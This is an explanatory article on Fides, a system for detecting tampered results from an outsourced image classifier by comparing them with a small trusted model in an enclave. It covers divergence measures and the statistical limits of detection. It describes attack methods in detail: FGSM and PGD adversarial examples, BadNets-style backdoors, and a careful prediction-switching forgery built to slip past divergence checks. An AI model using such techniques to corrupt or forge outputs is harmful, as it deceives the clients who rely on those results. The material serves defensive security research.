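# Detecting attacks on a deployed classifier from the client side and recovering the true class

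## What the client receives and where an attack can enter

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. For each picture, it computes a prediction vector, which lists a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. For CIFAR-10, a research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the vector has ten numbers that add up to one. For the larger ImageNet-1K collection, it has a thousand. Accurate classifiers tend to be large, and many people rent access to one. They send a picture to a machine that another party runs and receive the prediction vector, or sometimes only the predicted class. This arrangement is called machine learning as a service.

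The client, the party that submits the picture, cannot verify that the returned results are the model's actual results, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues point out. Running the model again would verify them, but *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) observes that a client who outsources the work typically lacks the resources to repeat it. The client needs a check that takes less computation, and which check will work depends on where the tampering took place.

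*A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation of Machine Learning-as-a-Service Inference* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) presents Fides, a system designed for this problem and the worked example here. Fides compares the deployed classifier's answer with that of a smaller trusted model, uses a trained network to detect whether the difference signals an attack, and tries to recover the true class if it does.

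### Three parties and one picture

Fides has three parties: a model provider, a client and an edge server. The provider, which the client trusts, trains the large classifier, called the service model. The edge server runs this model near the client, at the "edge" of the network, because uses such as driving or traffic monitoring need results sooner than a distant data centre can return them. Almost anyone may own the server. Kumar and colleagues allow for fixed infrastructure and for other users' laptops and phones, which may leave at any time and whose owners earn money by running services. Client and server authenticate each other before any work begins, so the client knows which machine it is dealing with, but not whether that machine will run the model correctly.

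Suppose the client wants to classify a photograph of a cat. It contacts an enclave on the edge server. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor isolates, so that even software with higher privileges on the same machine cannot read or alter its contents. Intel SGX is a common implementation. The client uses remote attestation to confirm that the enclave holds the expected code, then sends the photograph over an encrypted channel. The program in the enclave decrypts the photograph, passes a copy to the service model outside, and runs a smaller classifier, the verification model, on its own copy. The client receives a prediction vector from each model and feeds both to its detector.

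The provider builds the verification model by knowledge distillation. A small "student" network learns from labels, as in ordinary training, but also learns to reproduce the whole prediction vector of a large "teacher" network, including the probabilities for wrong classes. If the teacher gives an image of a cat 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and almost nothing for truck, the student can learn that the image resembles a dog more than a truck, which the label "cat" doesn't show. The student therefore tends to match the teacher's uncertainty as well as its top prediction, which makes it a useful standard of comparison.

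### Tampering with the input

The photograph is the earliest point at which an attacker can intervene. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known recipe, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

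$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction.

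Such small steps do so much damage because their effects add up across many pixels. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, the attack can shift that sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The client therefore cannot rely on a high top probability to rule out an attack.

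Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, with the gradient taken at the current picture $x^t$, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ maps the result back into the set of permitted changes around the original. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

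To steer the picture towards a chosen class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the sign of its gradient (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). The PGD formula in the Fides paper adds the sign instead and omits the step size. Taken literally, it would push the picture away from the target, so the versions given here are safer to implement.

### Tampering with the model

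An attacker who controls the server can leave the photograph alone and change the network. Altering some of the weights is a crude way to do this. A trojan, or backdoor, is more selective because the network behaves normally until an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. Their backdoored networks matched the best clean networks on the user's own training and validation pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Even after the sign detector was retrained for another task, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

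In Fides, the server can plant a trojan by further training the service model on images that contain the trigger. It can also attach extra layers that respond to the trigger, leaving the original weights unchanged.

### Tampering with the answer

The server can also run the right model on the right image and then alter the result, which Kumar and colleagues call prediction switching. In the naive form, the attacker returns any vector that gives a wrong class the highest probability. A more careful attacker changes the vector less. Suppose the genuine vector gives cat 0.70 and dog 0.20, with the remaining 0.10 spread over eight other classes. The attacker averages the top two values to get 0.45, then sets dog slightly above that and cat slightly below. With the margin that the Fides paper suggests, 0.01% of the average, dog becomes 0.450045 and cat 0.449955. The prediction is now dog, but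 the vector still adds up to one and the other eight entries are unchanged. In a stronger variant, the attacker trains its own verification model and uses it to keep the forged vector as close as possible to the genuine one.

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019), which presents a method for checking inference on untrusted devices, considers "lazy" operators who want payment without doing the computation. Such an operator may return random numbers or replay a valid answer from an earlier picture.

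Prediction switching needs no gradients or access to training, and it leaves no trace in the image or the weights. It also does not fit well into the usual taxonomies of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists six attacker capabilities, including control of training data, the model and test inputs. It does not list the ability to change an answer after the model produces it, and NIST leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

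Ordinary cybersecurity only partly protects the client. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system in which the server signs every response and includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the registered model. The signature proves which server sent the answer, but a compromised server can still run a different model or change the prediction before signing it. The paper acknowledges this gap and suggests either running the model inside an enclave or asking several independent servers and accepting an answer when, say, two out of three agree.

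### Whether the second model receives a clean picture

All the attacks in Fides happen at the edge server, and the client's photograph reaches the enclave before the server can alter it. Even with adversarial examples, the server can perturb only the copy that goes to the service model, while the verification model works on the photograph the client sent. Comparing the two models' answers can expose an attack because only the service model is under attack.

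An attacker can also perturb the picture before the client sends it. The client may have downloaded a doctored image or photographed a sign with a misleading sticker. Every model then receives the perturbed version, even if the server is honest. Such attacks occur in practice. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients.

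A second model gives much weaker protection here, because adversarial examples often carry over from one network to another. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained on adversarial examples, then showed the same altered digits to the original network, which had not had that training. The original misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of the digits crafted against it directly. The attack carried over only partly, but a second model that is wrong this often is a poor check.

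Distillation may make matters worse because it deliberately makes two models alike. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on a student distilled from several teachers transferred to an unseen model at least as well as those made on the whole set of teachers. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) proves that, under assumptions about how well the student learns, an attacker who keeps refining a student will find an example that also fools the teacher after finitely many rounds. Neither paper tests the pair of models in Fides, and Kumar and colleagues cite research in which distilled models resist adversarial examples better than their teachers. Still, a client whose pictures come from untrusted sources should expect cases in which both models choose the same wrong class and the detector reports nothing.

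| Where the tampering happens | What the two models receive | Detection that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Server perturbs its copy of the picture | Service model: perturbed; verification model: clean | Comparing the two predictions |
| Someone perturbs the picture before the client sends it | Both: perturbed | Examining the input, for instance by comparing one model's answers to the picture and to altered copies |
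| Server plants a trojan or alters weights | Both: the same picture | Comparing the two predictions; test queries, if they provoke the fault |
| Server rewrites the answer | Both: the same picture | Comparing the two predictions; test queries, if the server forges those answers as well |

Attacks that alter a picture in advance are hard to detect, but trojans are a partial exception. If the stop sign already carries the trigger sticker when the client photographs it, both models receive the sticker. As long as the verification model comes from a clean teacher, only the service model has learned to respond to the sticker, so the predictions should differ. Input tests can also fail, because they assume that the server returns the model's actual answers. A server that rewrites answers can also rewrite those for the altered copies.

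*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* defines verifiable inference as proving cryptographically that a prediction is exactly what the specified model produces on the declared input. If that input is an adversarially perturbed picture, the proof is still valid but the predicted class is wrong.

### What the attacker knows and cannot reach

Kumar and colleagues state their assumptions as a game between a challenger, who represents the defence, and an adversary. Both know the kind of data in use, the service model, how it was trained and the detection algorithm, but the challenger does not know the attack algorithm. The challenger trains the model and gives the adversary full access to it. The adversary then produces a forged prediction vector for some input, meaning that the two do not form an honest input-prediction pair, and gives the challenger both this vector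 and the genuine one. The challenger runs the detector to pick the genuine vector, and the adversary wins if the challenger picks the forged one.

A real client has a harder task than this challenger, which only has to pick the worse-looking of two vectors for the same picture. The client receives one vector from the service model and must accept or reject it without a genuine copy for comparison. It therefore needs a standard that holds across pictures, including those on which two honest models disagree.

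The attacker in Fides is otherwise strong. It knows the service model's architecture and weights and completely controls its execution. It may also know which defence is in place and design its attack around it. It cannot observe or alter the computation inside the enclave, or interrupt the verification model. The provider must also be honest, because it supplies both the verification model and the client's detector, and Kumar and colleagues exclude tampering with the verification model's starting weights. They address only the integrity of the answer, not whether the server can spy on the client's data or refuse to answer.

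### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag the item when its score passes a threshold. For example, a detector might give four attacked answers scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and four untouched answers scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, where a higher score is more suspicious. With the threshold at 3.5, the detector flags three of the four attacked answers, a true-positive rate of 75%, and one of the four untouched answers, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6 removes the false positive, but the detector then catches only half the attacks. Lowering it to 1.5 catches every attack but also flags half the untouched answers.

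The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked item scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. In the example, the attacked answer scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A detector that is no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

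For CheckNet on the MobileNet network, Comiter and colleagues report an AUC of 0.98 against random answers, 0.95 against deliberate changes of class and 0.88 against replayed answers. Replays are the hardest to detect because a replayed vector is a valid answer to a different picture. AUC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so a client also needs the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate it can accept.

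### One answer or a whole deployment

CheckNet also differs from Fides in that the user who does the checking owns the model and has a third party run it. Before handing the model over, the owner can retrain its last layer so that several groups of outputs each encode the answer, and later check that the groups agree. The third party does not know which outputs belong to which group. A client of someone else's service cannot prepare the model this way.

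An owner who rents machines has another advantage because it can keep the original model. It can send pictures for which it already knows the correct vector, spread them over days, and judge the deployment as a whole. A client with one photograph has to judge the answer for that photograph, usually at once and without knowing the correct one. Passing the owner's tests doesn't guarantee that the client's answer is correct, because a server may pass every test query and forge one answer that matters, and a trojaned model will pass any test that leaves out its trigger.

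## Measuring how far two predictions lie apart

In Fides, the client has two prediction vectors for the same photograph and must decide whether they differ more than they would without an attack. The top classes sometimes differ even without an attack, so comparing them alone isn't enough. A divergence measures the difference between the whole vectors as one number, which is zero when they are identical. Several divergences are in common use, and the choice affects which forgeries are easy to detect.

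For example, suppose a classifier has three classes: cat, dog and truck. For a photograph of a cat, the verification model returns $v = (0.85, 0.10, 0.05)$ and the unattacked service model returns $s = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03)$. A crude attacker swaps the top two probabilities and sends $(0.07, 0.90, 0.03)$. A more careful attacker averages them, with the same tiny margin as before, and sends $(0.48495, 0.48505, 0.03)$. All logarithms here are natural.

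### Kullback-Leibler divergence and cross-entropy

Most of the other measures build on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For vectors $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each class's term is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, multiplied by its probability in $p$. For $v$ against $s$, the three terms are −0.0486, 0.0357 and 0.0255, which add up to 0.0126. The sum is never negative, even when some of its terms are.

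KL is not symmetric. The careful forgery scores 0.34 with $v$ in first place and 0.48 with $v$ in second place, so a client has to use the same order every time. KL also has no upper limit, and it is finite only if $q_i$ is above zero wherever $p_i$ is. If the service model's probability for truck rounds to zero, $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,s)$ is infinite. Detectors still use KL. For example, *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses it to measure the distance between a classifier's answers to an image and to an altered copy.

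Cross-entropy is a close relative:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The extra term $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$, which is larger the more evenly $p$ spreads its probability. Cross-entropy is also asymmetric and unbounded, and it has the same problem with zeros. It is not a divergence, because identical vectors can score above zero. For example, $v$ scores 0.518 against itself. One version of Fides's learned detector takes the cross-entropy as its input. Suppose both models receive a blurred photograph and return exactly $(0.40, 0.35, 0.25)$. The cross-entropy is 1.08, while the careful forgery of the cat photograph scores only 0.86, so a client that used cross-entropy alone would rate the honest answer as more suspicious than the forgery.

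### Jeffreys and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jeffreys divergence removes the asymmetry by averaging the two directions of KL:

$$J(p, q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12\sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Against $v$, the honest answer scores about 0.012, the careful forgery 0.41 and the crude swap 1.86. Some papers, including *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019), leave out the factor of one half. Their values are twice as large, so a cut-off from one paper may not suit another.

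Jeffreys divergence is neither bounded nor normalised, although Kumar and colleagues, who use the half-sum, describe it as both. If two models are equally sure of opposite classes, with vectors $(1-\delta, \delta)$ and $(\delta, 1-\delta)$, their Jeffreys divergence is $(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$. This is 6.9 when $\delta$ is one in a thousand and 13.8 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero.

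Small probabilities make Jeffreys divergence hard to use in practice. It requires both vectors to be above zero in the same places, so programmers often replace zeros with a tiny floor value. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) objects that the right floor is hard to determine and that different users are unlikely to agree on one. In the example, suppose the honest service model returns $(0.90, 0.10, 0)$. Its divergence from $v$ is 0.27 with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and 0.62 with a floor of $10^{-12}$. The careful forgery's divergence is 0.41, so the choice of floor decides whether the forgery or the honest answer appears farther from $v$.

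Jensen-Shannon divergence is the bounded measure that the Fides description fits. It compares each vector with their average $m = \frac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Since $m_i$ is at least half of $p_i$, the ratio $p_i/m_i$ is at most 2, and the same holds for $q_i/m_i$. The divergence is therefore at most $\ln 2$, about 0.693, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. It is symmetric, and it needs no floor because $m_i$ is zero only where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are both zero. The honest answer with a zero for truck now scores 0.018, well below the careful forgery at 0.095.

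### Total variation and Wasserstein-1

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of classes. It is symmetric, ranges from 0 to 1 and is defined even when some probabilities are zero. It does not depend on ratios, so a change from 0.05 to 0.04 counts as much as one from 0.85 to 0.84.

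Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound*, showed that when the total variation is $t$, the half-sum Jeffreys divergence is at least $t\ln\frac{1+t}{1-t}$ and has no upper bound. In the example, the original honest answer and the one with a zero for truck both have a total variation of 0.05 from $v$. The Jeffreys divergence is 0.012 for the original and either 0.27 or 0.62 for the other, depending on the floor.

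Wasserstein-1 treats each vector as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other:

$$W_1(p, q) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,|x - y|$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving probability from class $x$ to class $y$. The measure needs a distance between classes. If every move costs 1, the result is total variation, as *Mimic and Classify* (2018) notes. If the distance is the difference between class numbers, $W_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between running totals:

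$$W_1(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big|\sum_{i\le k}p_i - \sum_{i\le k}q_i\Big|$$

With $K$ classes, this distance is symmetric, cannot exceed $K-1$ and stays finite when a probability is zero, but it depends on the order of the classes. CIFAR-10 lists them alphabetically, so moving probability from cat to deer counts as one step and from cat to truck as six. In the three-class example, the crude swap scores 0.80 in the order cat, dog, truck and 1.58 in the order cat, truck, dog, although the predictions are the same.

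| Measure, against $v$ | Symmetric | Upper limit | Honest answer | Top two averaged | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $v$ first | No | None | 0.013 | 0.34 | 1.93 |
| Cross-entropy, $v$ first | No | None | 0.53 | 0.86 | 2.45 |
| Jeffreys (half-sum) | Yes | None | 0.012 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Yes | 0.693 | 0.003 | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| Total variation | Yes | 1 | 0.05 | 0.385 | 0.80 |
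| Wasserstein-1, order cat, dog, truck | Yes | 2 | 0.07 | 0.385 | 0.80 |
| Wasserstein-1, order cat, truck, dog | Yes | 2 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.58 |

All of these measures rank the three answers in the same order here because the trusted comparison is a second model's answer to the same photograph. With another comparison, the ranking can reverse. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, use KL or total variation to compare a prediction vector with the average vector for the class it predicts. They reject the prediction if the divergence exceeds that class's mean divergence by a chosen number of standard deviations. This needs no second model, but the crude swap would probably pass, since $(0.07, 0.90, 0.03)$ looks like an ordinary confident answer for a dog. The careful forgery would look odd because it is split almost evenly between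 two classes.

### What attacks did to the divergence in Fides

Kumar and colleagues measured Jeffreys and Wasserstein-1 divergence between service and verification models before and after prediction switching. They used three families of image classifier (ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet) on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They separated the pictures on which the two models agreed before the attack from those with natural disagreement, where the models predicted different classes although nobody had interfered. The Jeffreys results, as mean ± standard deviation, were:

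| Data and model | Agreed, before | Agreed, after | Disagreed, before | Disagreed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.009 ± 0.009 | 13.09 ± 5.3 | 4.76 ± 1.99 | 1.75 ± 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.004 ± 0.0001 | 13.09 ± 4.37 | 4.83 ± 2.09 | 1.64 ± 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.000015 ± 0.000014 | 14.08 ± 4.17 | 4.04 ± 1.55 | 0.87 ± 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 9.53 ± 3.98 | 4.77 ± 1.69 | 3.67 ± 2.52 |
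| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.037 ± 0.035 | 10.25 ± 4.12 | 5.67 ± 0.035 | 4.50 ± 2.99 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet | 0.0085 ± 0.008 | 9.74 ± 4.07 | 4.87 ± 1.90 | 4.12 ± 3.05 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.035 ± 0.032 | 3.96 ± 2.16 | 1.30 ± 0.56 | 1.07 ± 0.58 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.065 ± 0.06 | 3.31 ± 1.82 | 1.20 ± 0.50 | 1.03 ± 0.54 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.216 ± 0.092 | 2.70 ± 1.37 | 0.94 ± 0.35 | 0.79 ± 0.34 |

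In all nine rows, the attack raised the mean where the models had agreed and lowered it where they had disagreed. The increase on CIFAR-10 was by a factor of more than a thousand, and the decrease on ImageNet was only slight.

The reversal occurs because the attacker has to change the service model's top class. If both models predict cat, any change of class moves the service model's answer away from the verification model's. Suppose instead that the service model correctly predicts cat, with $(0.75, 0.20, 0.05)$, and the verification model wrongly predicts dog, with $(0.15, 0.80, 0.05)$. The Jeffreys divergence is 0.90 before any attack. Averaging the top two probabilities of the service model's answer reduces it to 0.27. Swapping them reduces it to 0.009, because the forged answer nearly matches the verification model's mistake, and the client sees what looks like agreement between two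 models that haven't been tampered with.

The fall depends on the class the attacker picks. If it moves the 0.75 to truck, which neither model favoured, and returns $(0.05, 0.20, 0.75)$, the divergence rises to 1.42. Such a mixture may explain why the spread often grew. Kumar and colleagues write that an attack on disagreeing models narrows the distribution, and on CIFAR-10 it did. On CIFAR-100 the standard deviation went up for all three architectures, and on ImageNet for two of them. (The 0.035 for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 may be a misprint, since the same figure appears in that row for the agreeing models.)

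The Wasserstein-1 means moved in the same directions:

| Data and model | Agreed, before | Agreed, after | Disagreed, before | Disagreed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.0038 ± 0.0037 | 2.73 ± 0.76 | 1.87 ± 0.63 | 0.95 ± 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.0019 ± 0.0018 | 2.99 ± 1.00 | 2.04 ± 0.67 | 0.99 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 0.000013 ± 0.000012 | 2.98 ± 0.99 | 1.83 ± 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.47 |
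| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.160 ± 0.157 | 26.3 ± 13.3 | 23.9 ± 9.6 | 17.1 ± 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.153 ± 0.148 | 26.0 ± 12.0 | 24.0 ± 9.5 | 17.9 ± 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet | 0.048 ± 0.047 | 24.1 ± 12.1 | 22.5 ± 9.6 | 16.5 ± 9.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 1.25 ± 1.17 | 52.0 ± 46.8 | 69.1 ± 34.9 | 58.8 ± 33.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 2.96 ± 2.64 | 49.4 ± 43.3 | 66.1 ± 34.8 | 55.1 ± 29.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 38.8 ± 14.2 | 85.1 ± 36.0 | 67.0 ± 26.1 | 59.9 ± 22.9 |

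Kumar and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the trends do not depend on one measure. The directions of the trends support this, but the sizes of the figures are less informative because they may partly reflect how the classes were numbered. Values as high as 85 are possible only if classes can lie far apart, which suggests that the distance between two classes was the difference between their numbers. That would also explain the 38.8 for EfficientNet models that agreed, since moving a tenth of the probability 388 places along a list of a thousand classes is enough to produce it.

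### Why one cut-off fails

No single cut-off on the Jeffreys divergence between an answer and the verification model's answer works for all four groups, because attacks can produce divergences above or below those of natural disagreements. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the average divergence is 13.09 for attacks on pictures where the models agreed, 4.76 for natural disagreements, and 1.75 for attacks on pictures where the models had disagreed. If the client flags every answer above 3, it catches most attacks that started from agreement, but it also flags most natural disagreements and misses most attacks that started from disagreement. With a cut-off of 8, it accepts nearly all natural disagreements but also nearly all attacks that started from one. With a cut-off of 1, it catches more of those attacks but flags almost every natural disagreement.

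The client also cannot use separate rules for agreement and disagreement as the tables define them, because the tables sort pictures by what the models predicted before the attack, and the client sees only whether the two answers agree now. If the answers differ, the models may have disagreed without any attack, or an attack may have changed the answer of models that had agreed. On CIFAR-10 these two groups lie fairly far apart. If the answers match, the models may agree without any attack, or the attacker may have forged an answer that copies the verification model's mistake.

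A cut-off also does not transfer between data sets. A value of 5 separates many attacks on CIFAR-10 from disagreement without an attack, but on ImageNet even attacks on agreeing models average below 4. Kumar and colleagues train a small network as the detector because the cut-off depends on the model and data, and because the boundary between attacked and unattacked answers is not linear.

The measured gaps probably also overstate how well the client can detect attacks, because the tables do not separate naive prediction switching, which fully swaps the top two probabilities, from careful switching, which averages them. When two models are both nearly certain of the same class, averaging produces about a quarter of the Jeffreys divergence that a full swap does. If the CIFAR-10 figure of 13.09 came mainly from full swaps, careful switching of the same predictions would average about 3.3, which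 is below the 4.76 for genuine disagreement between models.

### The limit on any detector

When honest and attacked answers produce overlapping observations, no detector can separate them completely, however it was trained. Let $P$ be the distribution of whatever the detector observes on untouched answers, and $Q$ its distribution on attacked ones. Both run over many photographs, unlike a prediction vector, which runs over the classes for one. A detector flags some set $A$ of observations, so its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $P(A)$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacked answers it flags and the share of untouched answers it accepts:

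$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\big(Q(A) + 1 - P(A)\big) \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)\big)$$

The inequality holds because total variation is the largest value of $Q(A) - P(A)$ over all sets $A$. A detector reaches this limit if it flags exactly the observations that are more likely under attack than without one. Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies it to detectors of machine-written text.

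The Fides tables allow a rough estimate of how well the Jeffreys divergence separates natural disagreements from attacked ones. For ResNet on ImageNet, the reported values are 1.30 ± 0.56 for natural disagreements and 1.07 ± 0.58 for attacked ones. If both were normally distributed, the total variation between them would be about 0.16, and the best balanced accuracy would be 58%, against 50% for guessing. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a balanced accuracy of about 82%. These figures are only approximate, because a divergence is never negative and so can't be exactly normally distributed.

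These limits apply to a detector that receives only the Jeffreys divergence. One that receives both vectors may do better, because two very different pairs of vectors can have the same divergence. The best detector using only the divergence cannot outperform the best one using both vectors, because computing a score from data never increases the total variation. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, uses this general rule. Adding Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein-1 values to a detector that already receives both vectors may make it easier to train, but cannot raise its limit.

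An attacker can use the same mathematics to limit detection. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. If the attacker keeps the KL divergence between the two distributions of observations down to 0.1, their total variation is at most 0.31, so no detector can exceed about 65% balanced accuracy on single answers.

### Comparing batches

Many answers together carry more evidence than one. The KL divergence of independent answers adds up, so fifty answers at 0.1 each give 5, and the inequality then allows a total variation of up to 0.997. A client can therefore test whether a whole batch of answers looks honest. But it has only samples, and Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *DDAD* that total variation is hard to estimate from them because a finite batch poorly approximates a maximum over all possible sets.

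They use maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, instead. It starts from a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two items are. A Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. Let $w_x$ be the average similarity of two items drawn from the first distribution, $w_z$ that of two items from the second, and $c$ that of one item from each. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = w_x - 2c + w_z$$

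If the distributions are the same, items resemble each other as much across the batches as within them, and the result is zero. For two batches of $n$ items, Zhang and colleagues estimate it by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big[k(x_i, x_j) + k(z_i, z_j) - k(x_i, z_j) - k(z_i, x_j)\big]$$

If each batch has two items, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 within the batches and 0.3 and 0.4 across them, the estimate is $0.9 + 0.8 - 0.3 - 0.4 = 1.0$. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, so it can be slightly negative for two clean batches.

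MMD is symmetric, and its square cannot exceed 2 if the kernel ranges from 0 to 1. It needs a batch of trusted items for comparison and a "characteristic" kernel, meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Zhang and colleagues, who compare pictures rather than prediction vectors, combine a Gaussian kernel with one that compares features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. They then tune the kernel on clean and adversarial pictures so that MMD is large relative to its random variation.

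They also prove, for two classes, that a classifier's error on attacked pictures is at most its error on clean ones plus twice the total variation between the two distributions of pictures. An attacker who makes adversarial pictures statistically similar to clean ones to escape detection therefore also limits the damage. With a clean error of 5% and a total variation of 0.1, the error under attack cannot exceed 25%. The bound does not protect against prediction switching, which leaves the pictures unchanged and can still make every answer wrong. To detect prediction switching, the client would have to apply MMD to the answers.

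The client also cannot tell from a batch result which answer was forged. Zhang and colleagues note that rejecting a mixed batch discards clean items along with the attacked ones. If a server forges one answer in a thousand, the batch will look almost the same as an honest one, so the client has to judge each answer separately.

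## Giving the client a second prediction it can trust

The divergence measures work only if the client already has one prediction vector that nobody has altered. The model that produces this vector must need little enough computation to run on every photograph, and it must run where the server's operator cannot interfere. Fides uses a small, distilled copy of the service model inside an enclave. Other systems do without the enclave or verify the service model's computation itself, and their overheads differ widely.

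### Greedy distillation

The provider first trains the service model in the usual way on its private pictures. For the verification model, it takes a much smaller network that has already learned from public pictures, so its early layers respond to general features such as edges and textures. Kumar and colleagues adapt this network by a procedure they call greedy distillation transfer learning:

1. The provider freezes every layer except the last, which means that training cannot change the weights of the frozen layers.
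2. It makes one pass through the training pictures, adjusting the unfrozen part so that the small network's vectors move towards a mix of the service model's vectors and the true labels.
3. It compares the accuracy of the two models and stops training if the small network has passed a chosen fraction, $\lambda$, of the service model's accuracy.
4. Otherwise, it unfreezes the next layer back and returns to step 2.
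5. When training ends, it quantizes the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits.

The layers near the output therefore get the most training, and the earliest ones may get none. Training only a few layers at a time saves work and suits machines with little memory.

Let $s$ be the service model's vector, $v$ the verification model's, and $y$ a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Leaving aside one detail, the loss in step 2 is

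$$L = -\alpha\sum_i s_i \ln v_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_i y_i \ln v_i$$

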